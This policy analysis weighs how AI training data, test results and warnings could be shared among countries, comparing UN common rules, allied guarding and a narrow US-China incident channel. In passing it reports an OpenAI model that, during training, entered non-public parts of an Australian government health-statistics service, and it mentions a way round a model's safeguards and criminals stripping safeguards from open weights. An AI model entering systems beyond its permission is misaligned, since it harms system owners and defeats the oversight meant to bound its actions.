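Chinese developers have given poorer countries something useful by publishing model weights. A tester in Kenya has far better access to GLM-5.2 than to any leading closed American model. But easier export terms for members of China's own organisation look more like the terms of a large alliance than common rules.

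### A share of the benefits

Many developing countries want a share of the value that others create from their data. *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, an analysis of the working group's submissions by the Indian organisation IT for Change, found a recurring tension between free data flows and countries' unequal ability to profit from them. According to ODET, Africa has well under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. If data simply flowed freely, most of the profit would probably go to companies elsewhere. At the group's first meeting, the Gambia and Anita Gurumurthy, who runs IT for Change, asked for explicit remedies for such imbalances of power.

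Their demand also matters for safety, because testers need local data too. Participants at an ODET consultation in Pretoria complained of severe mistranslations in languages that developers had neglected. A laboratory with hardly any data in Chichewa, which millions of Malawians speak, will struggle to test whether a model's safeguards work in that language. Malawi could offer Chichewa text and recordings in return for the test results, and the developer would probably give up little by agreeing.

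Sharing money is harder because developers combine, transform and reuse data until nobody can easily tell how much one dataset contributed to the product. ODET calls this an unresolved traceability problem.

Suppose two countries each supply recordings in the same language for a speech-recognition model. The model recognises 40% of words with neither set, 80% with either set alone, and 85% with both. If the developer pays each country for the accuracy the model would lose without that country's recordings, each gets credit for 5 percentage points, although the two sets together added 45.

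Economists have a fairer formula, the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Here, whichever dataset is added first contributes 40 percentage points and the second contributes 5, so each country gets credit for 22.5 of the 45 points. But the exact calculation requires the developer to train a model for every combination of datasets, which means four models for two datasets and more than a million for 20. Researchers can estimate the answer with fewer training runs, but someone still has to convert percentage points into money and decide who owes what when another company distils the model.

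Some data owners charge for access, much as governments have bargained over virus samples. ODET describes a South African speech dataset that African researchers can use for free, while other users pay a fee that funds the collection of more local data. Charging works only if the owners can keep the data from people who have not paid, so it cannot help with text that developers have already copied from the web.

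The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data also wants developers to record where their training data came from, under what licence, and how they changed it. Communities could use these records to claim payment, and safety testers could use them to work out whether a failure came from the data or from the model's design. People who care about development and people who care about safety could probably work together most easily on this rule.

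### Whether separate data makes hostile models

Hung Tran's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (Policy Center for the New South, 2026) gives a different reason to worry about divided data. National data rules have different aims, such as privacy in Europe and control of information in China. Tran argues that these rules could produce separate and even contradictory bodies of data, and that models trained on them could give conflicting answers. As people and governments come to rely on those answers, mistrust between countries would grow. His most serious example is military command, where biased advice could contribute to unintended escalation.

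Tran's argument is conceptual, and he reports no comparison of answers from different countries' models. His first step is only partly convincing. Most of the data laws described above restrict personal records and sensitive government or industrial data. A privacy law that keeps medical records in Germany has little effect on what a model writes about Taiwan. Chinese censorship is a better example, because it changes which accounts of politics and history people publish and read. But Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, so the two countries' training data overlaps more than Tran's argument suggests.

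He also mentions that generative AI in China must not produce content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese developer would have to tune its model to comply, which could explain why its answers conflict with an American competitor's even if both models were trained on exactly the same data.

Researchers could separate the two causes with open-weight models. They could put the same questions about disputed borders or wars, in the same languages, to models from several countries, using versions from before and after the developers tuned them to behave acceptably. If the answers already differed by country before tuning, that would support Tran's explanation. If they differed only after tuning, sharing training data would do little to reduce the differences. The researchers would also need several models from each country, because two American models may also give different answers.

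Even if Tran is right about the danger, common access rules might not remove it. He acknowledges that a global pool of data would contain many contradictions, making it hard for a model to give coherent answers, and that cleaning the data cannot remove differences that governments put there on purpose. His argument is a good reason for governments to test how foreign models handle political disputes, especially before armed forces use them, but a weaker reason to pool their data.

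### Vague rules and self-interested ones

Critics expect rules that every country can accept to be too vague to change anything. UN documents give them some support. UN CEB's *Normative Foundations for International Data Governance* (2024), a paper from across the UN system, offers "solid starting blocks" and expressly does not claim to present universally agreed principles. When the working group's secretariat compiled existing principles, it kept finding the same few, such as consent, transparency, accountability and human rights. The United States, China and the EU could endorse these without repealing any restrictions. Chinese law, for example, already requires separate consent for most exports of personal data, and this has not made the data easier to share.

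The parent commission's work has the same weakness. In April 2026 the commission recommended a resolution encouraging partnerships to widen access to open models, open training data and computing power, according to UN CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). This encouragement does not oblige any country or company to provide any of these.

More precise rules might favour whoever drafted them. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that China shapes international norms and builds institutions as part of a campaign to control data. He says the Chinese committee that writes technical standards for data security also represents China on the main international committee for cybersecurity and privacy standards. The Chinese committee's 2025 plan, he adds, tells it to lead the development of such standards. But Cory also wants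 Washington to promote the privacy rules it favours and return to world trade talks with a clear position. He evidently objects to Chinese influence over the rules in particular, since he wants the United States to have more.

*The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) criticises American trade policy, arguing that agreements modelled on the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada restrict governments' ability to regulate data flows or require data to be stored locally.

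Supporters of the UN process can reply that this is a reason for an open forum. Powerful countries will write rules anyway, and a country that stays out of the drafting will have even less influence over them. Modified consensus also makes disagreements harder to hide behind bland wording, because the chair can record them. Members can be precise about technical matters even while they disagree about principles. At the first meeting, Alejandro Saucedo, a member from the retailer Zalando, proposed starting with practical foundations, including a shared classification of data, records of its origin and compatible access controls.

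This is a good reply on definitions and forms, but it doesn't answer Cory's more specific objection. He says that China's data laws bind companies but leave the state almost free to take what it wants. No independent court can stop it, and it has no duty to disclose what it takes. He concedes that public evidence doesn't settle whether Beijing deliberately uses Chinese companies to collect data abroad. But a foreign developer who sends user logs to a laboratory in Shanghai has to consider what the state could do. A common rule requiring the laboratory to delete the logs would not reassure the developer much, and none of the working group's four tracks covers inspections.

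Common rules look most promising for information that developers could safely disclose to everyone, such as a summary of their training data or an incident report without the details of the attack. The United States could accept a shared form for such reports without giving up its position in the working group.

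## The case for guarding data and sharing only with allies

A shared form for incident reports reveals little, but many officials would rather keep detailed test results, training data and access to models from rivals because these reveal more. In their view, safety depends largely on who has the strongest models, so a government that helps a rival catch up makes the world more dangerous, even if it only meant to share safety data.

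### The argument from a technological lead

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Advanced models and the data behind them give a state military and economic advantages.
2. Much of what helps people make models safer also helps them make models more capable.
3. A rival may take what it receives and give nothing back.
4. The world is safer if the more trustworthy side stays ahead.

Hacking is the clearest example of such an advantage. Two people told Reuters that Chinese authorities feared Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests, according to a report in The Straits Times. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said China needs its own Mythos.

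Safety work and capability work overlap. The techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can improve a rival's models, and so can their test environments. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how the American data company Mercor hired 256 professionals to build one set of tests. They spent five to ten days building simulated companies, with internal files and working software, where developers can test and train AI agents. These tests cover office work, not safety, but a simulated corporate network used to measure how well a model hacks would presumably also work well for training it to hack.

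The main evidence that a rival would not reciprocate is that Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to distill American models. This shows that companies acted without permission, but it is weaker evidence that the Chinese government would break an agreement it had signed.

The claim about trustworthiness is the hardest to establish, because each government will make it about itself. Americans can cite their independent courts and Cory's complaint that no such court restrains the Chinese state's access to data. But good courts don't guarantee careful developers, and a country with a lead of a few weeks might cut its own testing short to stay ahead. The argument is strongest when the lead is long enough to use. If American defenders had a powerful hacking model six months before anyone else, they could spend those months repairing flaws that other countries would later find with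 their own models.

### Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above concerns about safety or jobs, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In November he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

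The day before, President Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow rules that stifle AI. Accounts of his words differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation". The first wording would reject strict rules anywhere, while the second would mainly reject international ones. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also interprets his remarks as opposing global rules.

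The administration still cooperates with China on some things. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct line to alert each other to serious incidents. So the American position is roughly to guard models and data while exchanging methods and warnings.

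Bessent also claims that China is willing to talk about AI only because the United States is ahead. Beijing's worries about Mythos partly support this. But The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials with the same worries also considered guarding China's proprietary AI technology more closely, by making any leak or theft of it an offence under the national security law and by limiting who may fund AI start-ups. Dagher adds that the commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting transfers of their most important training data. An American lead may therefore make China more willing to talk but less willing to share its technology and data.

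European officials make a milder, more economic version of the case. The European Commission wants to safeguard Europe's data while staying open to "trusted partners" on fair and secure terms. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission plans to seek agreements with partner countries on sensitive data and on governments' access to it. The Commission has also asked businesses about the risk of sensitive information reaching foreign countries, according to CADE's *European Commission opens consultation on EU data sovereignty*.

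The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, talks more about using data than withholding it. In November she said Europe should use the data from its strong manufacturing industry to benefit from AI, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

### Exclusive data agreements

Some Americans want to use alliances to collect data as well as protect it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* (2025), by Tim Hwang and Josh Levine, notes that leading developers have already used most public data, so further progress depends increasingly on data that companies and governments keep to themselves. Hwang and Levine want US trade negotiators to license such data from allies so that American developers can train on it. Where possible, the licences would be exclusive, to keep the data from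 China.

In their full plan on rebuilding.tech, Hwang and Levine list the data they want most, including scientific research, health records, heavy industry, telecommunications and transport. A presidential commission of AI developers would advise on what to acquire. The White House science office would look for possible "data alliances" and for ways to deny important datasets to rivals. Hwang and Levine acknowledge that agreements made specifically for AI training are untried, but they see them as an extension of existing trade deals on data flows.

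The plan covers training data and would give allies no right to see American test results. It would improve safety only if a longer American lead would improve safety.

Allies might also refuse. Hwang and Levine want manufacturing data, which von der Leyen regards as Europe's advantage in AI. They also suggest exceptions to local privacy and intellectual property rules, which the EU would probably be reluctant to grant. Exclusivity would be expensive. According to Dagher, training environments sold exclusively cost four to five times as much as those sold to several buyers. If government datasets followed the same pattern, an ally that would charge $10 million for a non-exclusive license might charge $40 million or $50 million for an exclusive one.

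*How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, a blog post by guywj, points out that a one-off dataset gives its owner no further leverage once the training run ends. Data that needs constant renewal keeps the buyer coming back. An ally that wanted American test results in return for old hospital records would therefore do well to get the results before handing over the records.

Dagher focuses on denying data to China. He cites reports that the top six Chinese labs together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. The Justice Department's data rule doesn't stop these sales because it covers only personal data. Dagher would extend it to prohibit sales of custom training data to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, companies would have to find out who owned the buyer and what it planned to train.

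Dagher accepts that some data would still leak, but thinks the rule would be enforceable because data companies have only a few well-known customers. This is plausible for large contracts. It is less clear how long the rule would hold China back. Dagher says China's own data industry is immature, but losing its American suppliers would give it a strong reason to build a better one. Something similar may be happening with chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own.

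Trade law could be another obstacle. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson accepts that limiting access to data might slow competitors, but warns that it could violate international norms against discrimination in trade.

### Sharing as a two-player game

A simple game shows why two governments might each withhold data even if both would gain from sharing it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

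Suppose the United States and China each hold test results that the other wants. A country gains 10 points by receiving its rival's results. If it hands over its own, it loses 7 points because the rival gains ground, but recovers 3 because the rival's models become safer and do less harm abroad, for a net loss of 4 points.

| | China shares | China withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States shares** | US 6, China 6 | US −4, China 10 |
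| **United States withholds** | US 10, China −4 | US 0, China 0 |

If China shares, the United States gets 10 points by withholding and only 6 by sharing. If China withholds, the United States gets 0 by withholding and loses 4 by sharing. Withholding is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries withhold and get 0 points, although they would each get 6 if both shared.

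More generally, let *v* be the value of receiving the other side's data, *c* the competitive loss from sharing one's own, and *s* the safety benefit a side gets from sharing its own. If *c* is greater than *s*, each side does better by withholding, whatever the other does. Both would still gain from a mutual exchange if *v* + *s* is greater than *c*. For the weights of a country's best model, *c* may be so large that even a mutual exchange would leave the country worse off.

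The game also explains why the same government would share with allies. The United States loses less if Britain's models improve than if a rival's do. If *c* falls from 7 to 2 and *s* stays at 3, the United States gains a point by sharing, even if Britain sends nothing back.

Repeated exchanges can make sharing worthwhile between rivals. Suppose each side shares until the other cheats and then withholds for good, and let *p* be the chance that each exchange leads to another. Continued sharing is worth 6/(1 − *p*) points on average, while cheating brings 10 points once and nothing afterwards, so sharing is better if *p* is above 0.4. If cheating could go unnoticed for one extra round, *p* would have to be above about 0.63, which is one reason to want ways to verify what the other side sends.

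Supporters of guarding data can reply that AI is unlike ordinary repeated trade because one side might gain a decisive lead. If cheating once could win a lead worth 40 points, *p* would have to be above 0.85. A government that expects such a lead within a few years has little reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

Partial sharing reduces the sender's loss. An incident report that leaves out the details of the attack might give the receiver only 4 points, but the sender would lose just 1 point and get 2 back. Each side then gains 1 point by sharing, whether or not the other shares. If both share, each gets 5 points, almost as much as from exchanging everything.

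**A common danger** raises the safety benefit of sharing. An AI agent might, for example, spread through computer networks in both countries. If a government gains 8 points instead of 3 by warning its rival about the agent, it is better off sharing even if it loses the full 7 points by doing so. It would then send the warning without expecting one in return. This is probably why the United States and China could agree on an alert line while both were tightening their controls on technology.

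Much of the disagreement about guarding is therefore about the size of *c*. Someone will want to withhold test results if they think the results reveal how to build a better model, and to share them if they think the results mostly reveal faults. The game also counts only the two players' points, so it leaves out any losses to other countries that use American or Chinese models when both governments withhold.

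### Openly released weights

A government can guard only what its companies keep private. Most Chinese labs release their models with open weights (The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026). Once Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, no agreement between allies could undo the release. Distillation makes guarding harder still, because a Chinese developer can train a model on the outputs of a closed American one and then publish the weights.

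Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil closed American models and that the United States needs more open-source models to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). This is in some tension with guarding data, because Chinese developers could download those models too. It might still make sense if the aim is for businesses around the world to build on American models instead of Chinese ones.

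A government could also let companies publish their weaker models and keep the strongest closed. Open weights would then shorten the lead without ending it, though the remaining lead would vary by task. In December's small hacking test, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, so defenders who relied on Mythos 5 would have had little advantage.

China may eventually restrict its open releases. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced technology, according to The Straits Times. Their proposal would bar developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or let them offer those models only within China. If Beijing adopted these rules, guarding data would become easier for both countries, but foreign testers would lose the copies that let them examine Chinese models most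 thoroughly.

When a model's weights are public, there is little reason to keep most test results about it secret. The rival already has the model, so sharing the results gives it little competitive advantage, and the warnings could help people everywhere who run the model.

### Allies and countries outside the alliance

Rules among allies don't bind Chinese developers, whose models may do the most harm in countries that use them widely. Even if the United States and Britain agreed on good safety tests, a Chinese model in a Kenyan hospital could be no safer. Supporters of guarding data can reply that allies can still test Chinese models and publish warnings, as they did with Kimi K3, and offer better models of their own. This helps only if the hospital receives the warnings and can afford the alternative.

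Even allies can't be sure of access. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. In June, however, Washington barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A week after the government lifted the controls, Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times. An American lead does little to protect a European power grid if European defenders can't use the model.

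Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, says the United States has shown that it has an AI "kill switch", and reports a wave of British and EU measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Allies would probably want a written exemption for their testers before sharing much of their own data, even if the June order was, as a supporter of guarding might argue, a clumsy mistake that Washington corrected within three weeks.

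Secrecy can also hide an accident from the people it harms. The June order gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern. The company understood the concern to be about a way round Fable's safeguards, but a foreign bank using the model had even less information to judge whether it was at risk. China's proposed offence of leaking AI technology could have a similar effect. An engineer in Shanghai who discovered that a model was damaging a foreign customer's systems might not dare to explain why.

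Governments can keep the details of an attack secret and still warn people that a model is dangerous. The alert line between the American and Chinese governments could carry such warnings, but Kenya would depend on one of those governments to pass them on.

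## The case for separate safety work linked by a narrow channel

The alert line is the main result so far of a compromise between common rules for everyone and sharing only with allies. Supporters of this compromise want each country to make its own models safe, under its own laws and for its own reasons, while the two rivals exchange only testing methods and warnings. Neither side hands over training data, user logs or unpublished weights, so the exchange avoids most of the legal trouble that the testers in Shanghai and California ran into.

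### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and would treat any as a bonus. He expects the most important decisions to happen inside each country, where each government reduces the risks, whatever the other does, because its own security depends on it.

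Talks can still spread good safety techniques, so that a Chinese model is less likely to cause an accident that reaches American networks, and vice versa. They can also show each government what the other is doing about safety. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume it has none, and may then race harder.

Sheehan doesn't ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously" and test for it, the Americans can't simply believe them. But he thinks a proper technical discussion often reveals whether people have put real thought and work into a problem. This is plausible, since expertise is hard to fake in front of experts. The Americans would learn less from such a discussion about what Chinese companies do, because an official can understand a test perfectly while the developers he regulates skip it. Sheehan concedes that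 understanding a problem doesn't guarantee action on it.

He also expects each country to learn from the other. American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer, while Chinese regulators have spent about four years requiring companies to register and test their models. Sheehan thinks Washington should study how that system works without copying its controls on speech.

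Choosing which methods to share is the hard part, because a test for a dangerous ability can reveal much of how to build it. Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. In the earlier game, the safety benefit *s* would then far exceed the competitive loss *c*.

Officials can't settle this from the ratio alone, though. Suppose "safer" means fewer accidents, and a Chinese model has a 4% chance each year of causing a serious one abroad. A technique that removes a quarter of the risk would prevent one accident a century on average. If the chance were 0.4%, the same technique would prevent one accident in a thousand years, but the 2% gain in capability would harm the United States just as much. Officials therefore need to estimate how dangerous the rival's models are,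 which is one of the things they are least likely to know.

### Subjects to leave out

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's idea and narrow it. They want technical officials from both countries to meet regularly and compare notes. Neither side would have to accept limits in exchange for limits on the other, as in an arms-control negotiation. The talks would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could wreck critical infrastructure.

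| Subject | Sheehan | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | No bargaining; walk away if Chinese officials want nothing else | Keep them out of the talks |
| Binding limits on models | Unlikely now, welcome later | Not a goal; perhaps red lines once some trust exists |
| Open-weight models | Not discussed | Work on making them secure, but don't press China to restrict them |
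| Chinese access to leading American models | Not discussed | Keep it off the agenda |

MacCarthy and Schonander leave open weights out of their proposal because Chinese developers have built their business on them, and Beijing would see American pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety. The US government also encourages open models at home. The proposal also omits access to American models, which is too sensitive a subject in Washington, especially since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

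That last exclusion would limit what Chinese researchers can check. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a system's safety properly without access to it, which people in Washington can easily interpret as a request for sensitive technology. American testers can download most Chinese models and try a new method on them, but Chinese testers would have to rely on the Americans' account of how the method performed on Mythos.

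Other analysts wanted more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hoped for agreements placing some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals were too ambitious. By the end of September the two governments had agreed on a channel for incidents, though without the red lines.

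Several Chinese academics want something close to what Sheehan describes. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, collected their views, which don't represent official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on testing, parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and said China would not let the United States alone define the rules for assessing risk. She also wanted the global South involved, which would fit awkwardly with a channel between two countries.

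### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander say that American technical experts faced Chinese political officials and that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society thinks the American side also had too many generalists. Both accounts imply that at least one side had few people who knew how to test models.

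That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already favoured the policy, and the two negotiated when and where to announce it. The episode shows that parallel restraint can produce a joint statement, but it was an easy case because neither government had much reason to let a machine make that decision.

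The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed, and the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for about two years. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos had found unknown flaws in software revived their interest. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society notes that Washington issued no matching statement. According to aisafetychina, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" and expected talks within four to eight weeks.

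They took about four months. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House four days later.

*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026) then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The two countries also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes this text alongside the version from China's State Council, which is nearly identical but puts the next exchange "in" November and uses "AI" throughout. Each version covers the subject in about three sentences, and neither defines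 an incident.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not use the term in its own announcement. The difference could matter if one side later argued that an accident with an ordinary model fell outside an agreement about superintelligence.

The governments left the details for later. People on the Chinese negotiating side said time had been too short in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue) by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social-media account with links to the state broadcaster. The account said the countries still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report.

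It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and at what level. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen. A week later, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next) (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. According to a state television headline, however, China's commerce ministry described the September talks in New York as the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

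Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. They expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce will probably be left for that meeting, and mentions no plans for AI.

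### The incident channel as an access rule

A channel for incidents is a small data access rule, because it gives a foreign government information it would not otherwise get. A complete rule would answer the four questions below. By mid-November the governments had publicly answered parts of two of them.

| Question | What the governments have said | What remains undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a warning? | According to Bessent, a serious incident involving the sender's own models | What counts as serious, and whether a near miss does |
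| Who sends it? | Either government | Which office, and what developers must tell it |
| What must it contain? | Nothing public | The contents and the deadline |
| What may the receiver do with it? | Nothing public | Whether it may share, publish or exploit the information, and whether it must respond |

An accident at OpenAI shows why it matters which incidents governments must report. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the rule covered only serious harm, the US government could keep quiet about such a case, but if it covered any model that breaks into a government system, the US would have to warn China about the Australian incident.

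A low threshold for warnings would produce more of them, and each would reveal something about the sender's weaknesses to its rival. If the threshold were high, officials would first use the channel in an emergency, when they would have to interpret a message within hours. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. Routine warnings about small accidents might reduce that danger by giving both sides practice.

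Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is hard to apply to open weights. Suppose criminals in a third country download Kimi K3.1 Pro, remove its safeguards and attack American hospitals. A Chinese company made the model, but Beijing may know nothing about the attack. The Americans would know, but a duty to report incidents with their own models would not require them to tell anyone. The two governments would do better to place the duty on whichever country discovers the incident.

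The channel's staff will also depend on developers, who usually learn of an accident first. Asia Society notes that CAISI's testing arrangements with the leading American companies are all voluntary. Given China's rules on unpublished software flaws, a Chinese developer would also want assurance that a report to its own government could lawfully be shared with Washington. American data law is probably less of an obstacle because it exempts official business.

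The receiver's duties may be the hardest part to write. A government could promise to use a warning only for defence, but its security agencies can't forget a flaw they have read about, and the sender would struggle to check how they used it. A promise not to publish the warning would be easier to monitor, but it would also stop the receiver from alerting other countries, such as Kenya or Australia, unless the rule made an exception for countries in danger.

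Yuyuan Tantian's call for consequences when a side fails to report goes further than anything Sheehan or MacCarthy and Schonander propose. Such consequences would be hard to enforce, since a government that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened or the other side kept quiet. Regular messages confirming that there was nothing to report might help a little, because if an undisclosed accident came to light later, the sender would have made a false statement instead of just staying silent.

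### Missing agencies and staff

Even a well-written rule needs people who can carry it out. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical skill, security powers, diplomatic reach and access to the top leadership. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that officials who know how to test models have little say in decisions, which are made by people without that knowledge. It accepts that mistrust is still a fundamental problem but thinks bureaucracy may be the more immediate constraint.

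On the American side, Bessent has the president's authority, but his department has little experience with AI and his staff is small. CAISI has the most expertise in testing advanced models but no power over their release. The White House forced out its new head in April after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The pause must have been short or partial, because CAISI's joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3 came out in July. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, but it has no obvious place in talks led by the Treasury.

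China divides the work among even more bodies. The internet regulator controls what models may publish, the industry ministry writes technical standards, and the security ministries handle cyber threats. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but can't direct any of them. CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart is CnAISDA, a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American trade blacklist, so inviting it would be awkward.

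Events since the summer fit this account fairly well. Trade negotiators handled AI in September, and in October the foreign ministry couldn't or wouldn't say when the dialogue would meet. Asia Society had warned that support from leaders without the necessary staff "produces a channel rather than a process", and the leaders did agree on a channel.

The claim that bureaucracy matters more than mistrust is harder to support. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on its staffing, but a new president took office at the same time, and he might have dropped a well-staffed channel too. Mistrust can also cause the shortage of staff, because a government that expects little from talks has little reason to build an office for them. Talks that stalled even after both countries had named technical teams would count against Asia Society's explanation.

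The incident channel is also easier to staff than the wider dialogue. A few duty officers with a secure line can pass on a warning, whereas a useful discussion of how to test for biological risks needs specialists on both sides. Judging whether a warning is true and urgent does take expertise, but each government can consult its own experts.

### Too little to matter, too much to give away

Critics who want stronger rules think warnings come too late. Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's agenda includes testing before release, but as an exchange of good practice that does not require anyone to test. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,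 according to The Straits Times.

A deeper version of this criticism is that exchanging safety methods would not slow the race. Two developers might each prefer to spend another month on safety tests, but only if the other waits too. Better methods would improve their tests without assuring either developer that the other will wait. Sheehan answers that governments will feel less pressure to rush if they know more about each other's precautions. That may help when their fears are exaggerated, but if a rival really is neglecting safety, better information would confirm the fear.

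Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. But stronger agreements need ways to check compliance, and these can't be improvised in a crisis. Working in parallel makes more sense as a first step if engineers develop those methods in the meantime.

Other critics think even this much exchange discloses too much. Hacking is the most sensitive subject, since Americans accuse China of breaking into their critical infrastructure. Sheehan would shift risky conversations from specifics to general approaches. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, would likewise start by sharing technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

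Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants terrorists to learn how to make them. Starting there makes sense for the dialogue but helps the incident channel less, since the channel's first use would most likely be to report a model that breaks into computers. The governments would then have to share warnings in the field where they trust each other least, though they could leave out the details of an attack.

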